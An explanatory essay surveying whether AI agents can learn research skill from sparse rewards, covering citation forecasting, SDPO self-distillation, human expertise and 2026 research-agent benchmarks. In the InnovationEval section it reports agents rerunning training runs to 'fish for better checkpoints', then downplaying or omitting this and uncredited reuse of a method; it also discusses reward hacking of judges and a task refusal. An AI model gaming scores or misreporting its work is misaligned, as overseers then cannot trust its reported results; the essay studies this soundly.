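*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models forecast citations, conference awards, researchers' future topics and benchmark scores. In one citation task, a model had to pick which of four 2025 papers from the same conference had the most citations by November 2025. Giving models tools to explore earlier papers raised accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points. Awards were harder to predict, and the best model chose the right one of four award levels for 33.6% of the new papers, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

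### Attention, memory and untried ideas

Citations measure how much attention a paper receives, which depends partly on its topic and how easily others can use it. When Tong and colleagues' judge compared an RL algorithm with a method for generating training data, it correctly predicted that the algorithm would be cited more, partly on the grounds that optimization algorithms stay relevant for longer. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but rewarding agents for predicted citations would push them all towards popular kinds of paper. More agents would then write such papers and cite each other, which would make the predictions look even more accurate.

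A model may also remember the outcome. The model in *HindSight* had training data up to December 2023, six months past the cutoff for the papers it could search. IP-Adapter appeared during those six months, so the model may already have read about the method when it proposed a similar one. Ye and colleagues looked for signs of memory by comparing accuracy on awards before and after their cutoff. If the models were relying on memory, they should have done worse on the later papers. Only three of 11 did, and seven did better, but the two sets of papers may have differed in difficulty.

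Delayed recognition is hard to test with papers the models cannot have seen, because those papers are so recent. Tong and colleagues' cleanest test used 194 pairs of papers published between September and December 2025, after the models' release. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when the papers had been out for less than a year. The other clean tests cover similarly short periods. A ten-year test of today's models on unseen papers would finish in the mid-2030s.

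Ideas that nobody tried have no outcome, so the tests based on finished papers leave them out, while *HindSight* scores them the same as bad ideas. Jiang acknowledges this problem and the bias towards ideas that resemble published work. In 1963, a 30-month test of this kind would probably have given backpropagation a score of zero.

Expert opinion is available sooner than citations and can cover untried ideas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. They estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But the ideas experts prefer may not be the ones that work. Scientists' ratings of an unchanged idea also shifted between sessions in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), although the importance they gave to each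 criterion stayed stable.

### Estimating value before the outcome arrives

RL has a standard answer to delayed rewards. The training procedure learns a value estimate, $V(s)$, which predicts the total future reward from situation $s$. It can then judge each step by how much the estimate changes:

$$\text{signal} = r + \gamma V(s_{\text{after}}) - V(s_{\text{before}})$$

If an estimator raises a proposed network design's chance of wide use from 10% to 25% after a successful pilot experiment, the agent gets a signal of 0.15 straight away, assuming no immediate reward and no discounting. The estimate averages over later decisions, which removes most of the noise they would add. Programs that play chess or Go learn in a similar way, so they can tell a good position from a bad one before the game ends.

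Estimates of a research idea's eventual value are harder to check than a game program's estimates, which can be compared with millions of finished games played under fixed rules. Research offers few finished cases, each takes a long time, and changes in hardware keep altering which ideas work. An agent trained on such estimates would also be rewarded for exploiting the estimator's mistakes, just as it would be for exploiting a judge's biases. Tong and colleagues' judge is an early version of such an estimator, but the evidence so far covers only its predictions about papers written by humans, not the results of the ideas it encouraged.

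A convincing test would begin before anyone knew the outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn classify *TastyBench*, *HindSight*, *Proof of Time* and the study by Tong and colleagues as retrospective, because these studies rank finished papers or match ideas to them. They count *TASTE* as prospective, but it scores models against experts' preferences rather than results. Researchers could instead have an agent write several hundred ideas, without invented results, and have the estimator score them. They would then randomly choose 63 high-scoring and 63 low-scoring ideas, have the same coding agent implement them all, and measure how well each worked. Including low-scoring ideas is essential for finding out what the estimator wrongly rejected. By the earlier formula, 126 ideas are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups. At 40 H100-hours per idea and $2.50 an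 hour, the experiments would cost about $12,600.

That experiment covers only ideas that work soon. To test whether a model can recognise ideas that take years to prove useful, researchers could train one solely on text from before, say, 2005 and ask it which neglected papers of the time deserved more attention. They could then compare its choices with what happened over the next 20 years, which its training data would not cover. The model would have much less text to learn from than current models, so a poor result might only show that it was weak.

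Even a modestly accurate estimator would be useful. If 1 in 1,000 neglected papers is eventually recognised as valuable, a set of 100,000 contains about 100 of these sleeping beauties. If an estimator ranked half of them in its top 1%, that list of 1,000 papers would contain 50 valuable ones. The other 950 would be false leads, but if each idea needed only a 40-hour experiment on current hardware, agents could test the whole list for about $100,000.

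## What human researchers show about learning from little feedback

People become good researchers with far fewer than 64,000 attempts. Someone who finishes three projects a year has completed thirty after ten years. Feedback on each project, such as whether other teams adopt the method, comes late and is often ambiguous, yet some of these researchers become excellent. If they learned from so little reward, perhaps an agent could too.

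RL currently needs far more attempts. Guo and colleagues used about 5.3 million, and a small mathematics run in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used about 320,000. The earlier worked example used 64,000 episodes, which is still about 2,000 times as many as thirty projects.

The argument from human researchers has three premises:

1. Some people's research improves a great deal over a few dozen projects.
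2. They get little feedback on a project apart from its late verdict.
3. They bring no advantage to the work that a language model lacks.

If all three premises hold, some method can turn a few dozen rewards into research skill. The second premise is the weakest, and a calculation shows why.

### How much a verdict can teach

Ord's limit of one bit for a pass-or-fail reward holds however long the episode lasts. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in a reward is

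$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.1 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. A success at 1% is very informative (6.6 bits), but 99 of every 100 attempts fail, and each failure carries almost nothing.

An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast separates two causes of inefficiency:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{compute}} = \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{compute}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{attempt}}$$

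Long attempts reduce the first factor and rare successes reduce the second, so a hard research project lowers both. Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative quotes Steve Newman as saying, about training agents on month-long projects, that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines used this argument to predict that a small add-on to a model would have room for everything their mathematics run taught, since the run could supply at most 320,000 bits. They trained an add-on with 3 million parameters and left the model's own 8 billion parameters unchanged. This worked as well as training the whole model. The result fits the argument, although it does not measure how many bits the model absorbed.

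In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy describes RL as "sucking supervision through a straw". He objects that RL applies one final reward to every token, so even the mistaken steps in a successful attempt are rewarded.

The same calculation applies to people. Thirty pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most 30 bits, about as much as ten tokens of text at Ord's estimate of three bits per token. That is too little for anyone to learn research taste from, so researchers must either already have much of the skill or learn it from something other than the verdicts.

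Counting bits can also make RL look worse than it is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which is basically impossible in pre-training. It attributes this to the fact that most of the bits in pre-training concern tokens that have little to do with any particular task, while every bit of reward concerns success. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts supplies many more bits but usually works less well than RL. But the essay acknowledges that a few bits are enough only when the model nearly has the skill already. Companies therefore train models on examples of similar work before RL begins, which is one use for the research records described earlier.

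### Feedback between the verdicts

A researcher learns something whenever code crashes, a plot looks odd, a supervisor frowns at a plan or a result is surprising. If this happens 20 times a day for 220 working days a year, ten years supply 44,000 pieces of feedback, not far from the 64,000 rewards in the worked example. Each piece also concerns a particular decision, which makes credit assignment easier.

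Frequent feedback trains some skills better than others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when to trust professional intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders, but they largely agreed, concluding that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler give similar conditions in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Some parts of research meet these conditions better than others.

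| Skill | Usual feedback | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | An error message within minutes | Yes |
| Designing an experiment | A result within days, sometimes hard to interpret | Partly |
| Judging whether a small gain is real | None, unless somebody repeats the run | Rarely |
| Choosing a problem | Adoption or neglect, months or years later | Rarely |

In a 1969 study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists, including two authors of statistics textbooks, how large a sample various experiments needed. The methodologists knew how to calculate the answer but relied on intuition and got it wrong, an error that years of doing research had not corrected.

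Kahneman and Klein also cite James Shanteau's review of professions, which found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and chess masters, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. The finding about physicists gives some support to the argument from human researchers, but it doesn't show that physicists are good at every part of their work. Auditors, for example, can be skilled with accounts receivable but much less so at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule.

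Misleading feedback is worse than none. An early 20th-century physician often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true. Similarly, a supervisor who talks every student out of an unusual idea will seem to have been right, because nobody tests the idea and it never succeeds.

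The experience of human researchers is good evidence that people can learn debugging and experimental design from the feedback they get, but weaker evidence that they can learn to choose problems. Human taste in research ideas may also be easier to match than its reputation implies. In a small comparison by Wen, Si and colleagues, the experts' majority vote picked the better of two research ideas slightly less than half the time.

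Simple formulas often do well where cues are weak. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Another study fitted a statistical model to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it weighed the evidence the same way every time. An agent trained to imitate researchers might surpass them for the same reason, if their judgments are inconsistent but right on average.

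### What people start with

A human researcher begins with abilities that evolution produced and with about twenty years of learning. How much these explain is disputed.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, a difference of close to a million-fold. He doubts that evolution makes up the difference by supplying knowledge, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution more probably supplied a good way of learning.

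Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel calculates that size alone could not close the gap. In the scaling law given earlier, the model-size and data terms are about equal when compute is divided optimally. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, so the data term could nearly double without raising the loss. This would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

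*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that comparing people with new networks is unfair, because people bring a lifetime of learning to a new task. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies or keys. People then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2, and their exploration became almost random. An RL agent playing a related game was largely unaffected by the loss of such cues, because it had never used them.

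In the comments on that essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes replies that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours after learning from 18 years of general experience. The essay's author gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives reasons to doubt two other explanations for the gap. One is the vast stream of images and sounds people receive besides language, but deaf or blind people often have normal reasoning ability without much of it. The other is children's freedom to explore, but what they choose to explore does not look especially informative.

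A research agent does not start from nothing either. It starts as a language model trained on far more papers than any student has read, so the useful comparison is how much teaching each needs to learn something new. Patel thinks models do badly on this comparison too. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples and grading criteria for each skill they want a model to learn. This is better evidence of inefficiency than the million-fold gap, although companies may buy so much data because it is worth the price, even if a model could learn from less.

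### Talent, luck and other people's knowledge

Few people become excellent researchers, so some of the apparent learning may be selection. If 1,000 students each attempt five projects, and every project has a 20% chance of success whatever the student does, about seven students will succeed at least four times and look brilliant without having learned anything. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance tend to become overconfident.

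Following the same people over time would distinguish between luck, talent and learning. If the seven were lucky, only about a fifth of their later projects would succeed. If they were talented from the start, their first projects would already be better than other people's. Each person's work would improve over time only if they were learning. Kahneman and Klein think that talent and learning both matter, since not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster.

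Selection is a smaller problem for AI, because a company that finds one excellent agent can copy it. But by the earlier formula, telling apart two agents that differ by half a standard deviation takes 63 projects each, so testing 100 candidates that thoroughly would take 6,300 projects.

Researchers may also learn much of their skill from their community. Colleagues and reviewers insist on baselines and more than one seed, so a new student does not have to discover the need for them alone. A nursing study that Kahneman and Klein describe shows how mentoring might pass on less explicit knowledge. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs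 in adults. They then built a course that taught new nurses the cues.

A student who takes such a course learns from thousands of cases without waiting for their outcomes. Language models can also learn from written advice, as Gong and colleagues found with lessons drawn from project histories. But infections have reliable early signs, and promising research directions may not.

### Learning more from each attempt

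Despite these objections, the example of human researchers still shows that a learner with useful prior knowledge and informative observations needs few final rewards. Several training methods try to use the observations that a pass-or-fail score leaves out.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have a model reconsider its own attempt after reading feedback. Their method is called SDPO, and agents in the InnovationEval benchmark have it as a target. In one example, the model has to write a function that returns "all numbers from 1 to n", and it writes code that counts up to and including $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." The method then works as follows:

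1. The model reads the question and the feedback together. In this role it is the "self-teacher".
2. It does not write a new answer. It calculates how probable each token of the old answer now seems.
3. Training compares these probabilities with the original ones and moves the model, without the feedback, towards the self-teacher's view.

The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

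where $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. Suppose the plus sign in "n + 1" had a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.1 after it. Its advantage is about −2.2, while tokens that the feedback does not affect stay near zero. Ordinary RL would penalize the whole answer equally.

SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 131 recent programming problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, while a strong version of ordinary RL reached 41.2%. SDPO matched ordinary RL's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It still beat ordinary RL when the team averaged the advantages into one number per answer, so part of the gain came from the feedback itself.

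The feedback included a correct solution whenever another attempt at the same problem had found one. The model reached 39.9% after 60 steps with error messages alone, and 48.3% when it also received these solutions. This is a concern for research, where every attempt may fail, leaving no correct solution to include. SDPO still helped on very hard problems that the model almost never solved. Ordinary RL learns nothing on such problems until the first success, but SDPO learned from error messages and needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

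The method also depends on how well the model can diagnose its mistakes. SDPO did worse than ordinary RL with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its relative performance improved with model size up to the largest tested, 8 billion, which is encouraging for frontier models. Two follow-ups adjust SDPO's updates. *DemoPSD* (2026) does so based on how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) does so based on how often the model solves the problem.

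A research agent could use a training log as feedback. If the error on Zulu began to rise after the fourth pass through the Zulu pages, the agent could make that much repetition less likely in future plans without changing its sensible choice of baseline. But mistakes are rarely as clear from a log as from an error message. If the run failed because of an unlucky random seed, the agent, acting as its own teacher, might make a good decision less likely in future plans.

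*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that **learned critics**, which supply value estimates of the kind described in the previous section, have done worse than simpler methods for language models. Karpathy recalls a model that appeared to have solved mathematics completely because its answers ended in "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge scoring them happened to rate as perfect. He thinks training against such a judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 1,000.

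In written reflection, a model uses feedback to write a better attempt. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model to imitate the successful corrections it wrote this way. It reached 42.7%, well below SDPO, and had to generate twice as many answers per step. Karpathy says that a model asked to reflect on a chapter ten times produces much the same thoughts each time, and gets worse if it trains on too many of them. People avoid this partly by talking to each other.

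Nobody has shown that improvements like SDPO's fourfold saving multiply when combined. If they did, between five and six of them would reduce 64,000 episodes to about thirty. Smaller savings would still matter where experiments are expensive. Cutting episodes a hundredfold would reduce the earlier $1.6 billion bill to $16 million.

### Whether agents must keep learning on the job

A human researcher keeps learning throughout a project. Most language models stop changing when their training ends, and what an agent discovers afterwards is kept only in its notes or in the text it can currently read. Continual learning would keep updating the model's parameters while the agent works.

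Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that companies are discarding their most valuable data by not training on what models experience at work. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and Khurram Javed argue more generally that an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Research seems a clear example, since its purpose is to find out things that were not in the training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which would make prior training a poor substitute for learning on the job.

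Patel says AI companies are betting on the opposing view, that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model to work on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The model could then learn what it needs within a project by reading its own notes. A company could afford inefficient training because it would pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is also less sceptical than Patel about progress without continual learning.

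A company can also retrain its models every few months on what their copies have learned. This is slower than a person's daily learning, but it pools the experience of thousands of projects. Retraining can make a model forget old skills, but this looks manageable, at least over one round of training. Sutton and Javed call severe forgetting "totally curable". When Hübotter and colleagues trained their model on programming, its average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with ordinary RL.

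The disagreement depends largely on how much of what a researcher learns can be written down. An agent can easily record that a filter failed on Zulu, but a sense that a training curve looks wrong is harder to put into notes, as the nurses' difficulty explaining their judgments suggests. The evidence from Qin and colleagues' short tasks is mixed. Files and conversation from earlier tasks gave agents a large early lead, but it had almost disappeared by the end.

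Companies may not need to settle the question first. According to Patel, they plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. The plan relies on agents that learn inefficiently to find a better way to learn. At least some of the experiments are small enough for the agents to try many ideas. For example, Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions and tool use each took about six hours on four GPUs.

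## How current agents perform with and without a clear score

Whether agents could discover a better way to learn depends on how well they do research now. If the argument for a long delay is right, current agents should do well when each experiment returns a clear score and badly when nobody has defined success. Evaluations published in 2026 cover both cases and several in between.

### A fixed problem with a clear score

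Agents get the clearest scores in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark. It splits the work between two agents so that good programming cannot make up for a poor choice of experiments. The Researcher, the model under test, reads the task and describes each experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the results without interpreting them. A third model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The Researcher gets a score on validation data after each experiment that produces a submission, but the final result depends on test data it never sees.

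The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They directed the same Coder under the same limit of 40 H100-hours, and the Coder was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature. Experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task is the best attempt from at least two experts, so a model with a multiplier of 1 is better than a typical expert in the study.

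Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, most of them six times per task. The table shows some of the results. A final score of 0 corresponds to a deliberately weak solution, and 1 corresponds to the best expert's result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
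| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the best expert's result in about 17 of the 40 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers vary so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changes its result. Its runs cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary.

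The best models' multipliers have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can diverge because late experiments usually add little to the score, so a slightly better agent may reach the expert's result many hours sooner and still finish only slightly ahead. A higher multiplier directly helps a company that is short of compute, but it helps less if the company wants a result that nobody has reached before.

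The experts were still better at judging whether a gain was real. The strongest of them used their early measurements of noise to discard any single-run gain smaller than the usual spread. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

More thinking between experiments may help agents. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The model began writing down numerical predictions and listing conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the uncertainty interval includes no improvement.

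Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access classify 540 final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published components, some modified a component, and none introduced a new one. Another 1,600 or so experiments from the best runs also contained no inventions. Under the same labelling, 20% of the human submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components, 8% modified a component, and none introduced a new one. Agents therefore beat the experts on a benchmark where neither group invented anything, so it cannot show how the two would compare on a problem that needs a new idea.

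### The same problems with the score hidden

Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score for four of the tasks. The Researcher had no validation data, no scoring program and no results from either. They told it that a hidden score existed but not how to calculate it, though they gave enough description that success would not depend on luck.

Without access to the score, Opus 5.0's multiplier on these tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the interval for Opus 5.0 runs from 19% to 104% of its normal multiplier. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts who set the baseline had access to the score and would probably have done worse without it.

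Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its results on these test sets often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often searched for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Frontier researchers usually have to create their own measures of progress, and Opus 5.0 took a more sensible approach to this than Opus 4.5.

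In a rough comparison based on two models, the multiplier rose 8-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 with the score visible and 9.5-fold with it hidden. If hiding the score halves the multiplier and the multiplier doubles every three months, an agent without the score performs about as well as an agent with it did three months earlier.

Three months is probably too short a lag for most research. The hidden score still measured a goal that somebody else had chosen and that the instructions described. A researcher who studies why a model is poor at Zulu may first have to decide what would count as an explanation.

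### A clear score that needs a new method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test that does require invention. InnovationEval, developed at Epoch AI, gives an agent a strong existing training method and requires it to develop a better one. The standard of success is SDPO, the self-distillation method described in the previous section. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

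On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents reran almost identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. The earlier analysis of noise predicts this when an agent can choose which run counts. This behavior also makes the agents' work less valuable, because a person has to check every claimed improvement.

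Fable 5 did not match the published SDPO result even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. Neither did GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, newer models whose training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results.

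Fable 5.1 had a method that works and abandoned it, so a shortage of ideas cannot explain the whole failure. The cause could be faulty code, a poor reading of noisy results, or both. Better training on scored tasks might fix either problem, since success in this case is ultimately measured by an ordinary benchmark score.

InnovationEval sets a high standard, since SDPO is a published success and many human projects with the same aim produce nothing comparable. Owen and Bye do not report how often a skilled team would find an equally good method with 3,000 GPU-hours, so the 15% figure does not measure the gap between agents and typical researchers. The test covers only one innovation so far. Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

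*ResearchGym* (2026) reports that on a similar test, an older agent based on GPT-5 beat the provided baselines in only one of 15 runs across five research tasks. GPT-5's multiplier on TasteVal is about a nineteenth of Opus 5.5's, so the result is more useful as a starting point for measuring progress than as evidence about current agents.

### Open questions graded by the original researchers

Some research has no score, so people have to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The graders had spent months on the same questions.

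Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. One was how a language model's personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it was built for. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on its own text generation, and separate credits for GPUs. It had to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

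The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1, both clear rejections. Twelve colleagues had earlier estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median was 30%. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered expected errors that the agent could not resolve, but the agents completed large literature reviews, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed help with only one software fault.

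The agents started with hypotheses similar to those of the original researchers, but rejected them after small experiments on synthetic or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detection agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the 110 hours left before the original deadline documenting a negative result. One grader called its conclusion that no useful signal existed "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

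Each agent could have a separate copy of the model review its paper. Across about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they did not change direction. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

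Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer of this kind could drive rapid progress through RL. Their experiment cannot show whether their reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewer was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

Some of the agents' mistakes would be easy to penalize during training because a simple program can check for them. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, and both agents ignored rules about how long to explore. Each agent also left more than half of its text-generation budget unused. Checking whether an agent gave up on a hypothesis too soon is much harder, because somebody would have to find out what a better experiment would have shown.

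The team repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case the original software had caused the poor result. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found and used real data, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on synthetic changes, but it also ended with a negative result and no new contribution.

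Neither the length of the work nor the software seems to explain the failure by itself, because an older model with a similar setup had built and released an iPhone app on its own. The agents in the shadow evaluation showed no significant reward hacking, unlike those in InnovationEval. This may be because rerunning an experiment can raise a benchmark score but does little to improve a paper that experts will read closely.

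Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. Human researchers had months and far more GPU time, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, which left much of theirs unused. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

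The shadow evaluation's results also depend on the models it tested. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both below the expert baseline on TasteVal, even with a clear score. They were therefore somewhat worse than good researchers at choosing experiments, and the shadow evaluation compared them with researchers good enough to write a strong conference paper. Nobody has yet reported shadow evaluation results for Opus 5.5.

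### Time horizons and tasks that need judgement

METR, which also studied the NanoGPT speed-run, has tracked progress over a longer period. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, reports that time horizons on largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. These horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

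The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

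METR also set tasks that require judgement. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The same article reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

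These two findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's standard without being useful enough to adopt. Either way, performance improved over the year, but a verbal rating is not enough to tell whether it improved as quickly as the time horizons did. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Did skill at scored tasks carry over?

Jaffe and Sherburn raise the possibility that companies do not yet train models directly on choosing experiments. If so, the improvement on TasteVal must be a by-product of other training, which would be strong evidence of transfer. However, the companies do not disclose enough about their training to confirm this. TasteVal also resembles the scored tasks that companies could use for training more than it resembles open-ended research.

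Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are easy. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training may not have focused on this kind of setup, although it had too little earlier data to be sure. If training had improved research skill in general, progress on WeirdML should probably have sped up too.

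Agents can also be tested outside benchmarks, on companies' own work. In November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

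These rates are far below what METR's horizons would suggest, but a missing reward cannot be the only reason. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users, even though such code is fairly easy to test for speed and correctness. Incomplete instructions and complicated existing software can also make real tasks hard, in coding as well as research.

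### A lasting gap or a lag

Agents do worse without a clear score in most of these evaluations. The gap may last because training cannot reward the missing skills. Or it may be a lag, with performance without a score improving about as fast as performance with one. Poor performance today is compatible with both explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence about rates of improvement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that there is a lasting gap between the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and the length estimated from METR's benchmark. He finds that the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer. He also finds that the task length inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates predicted, so the gap widened.

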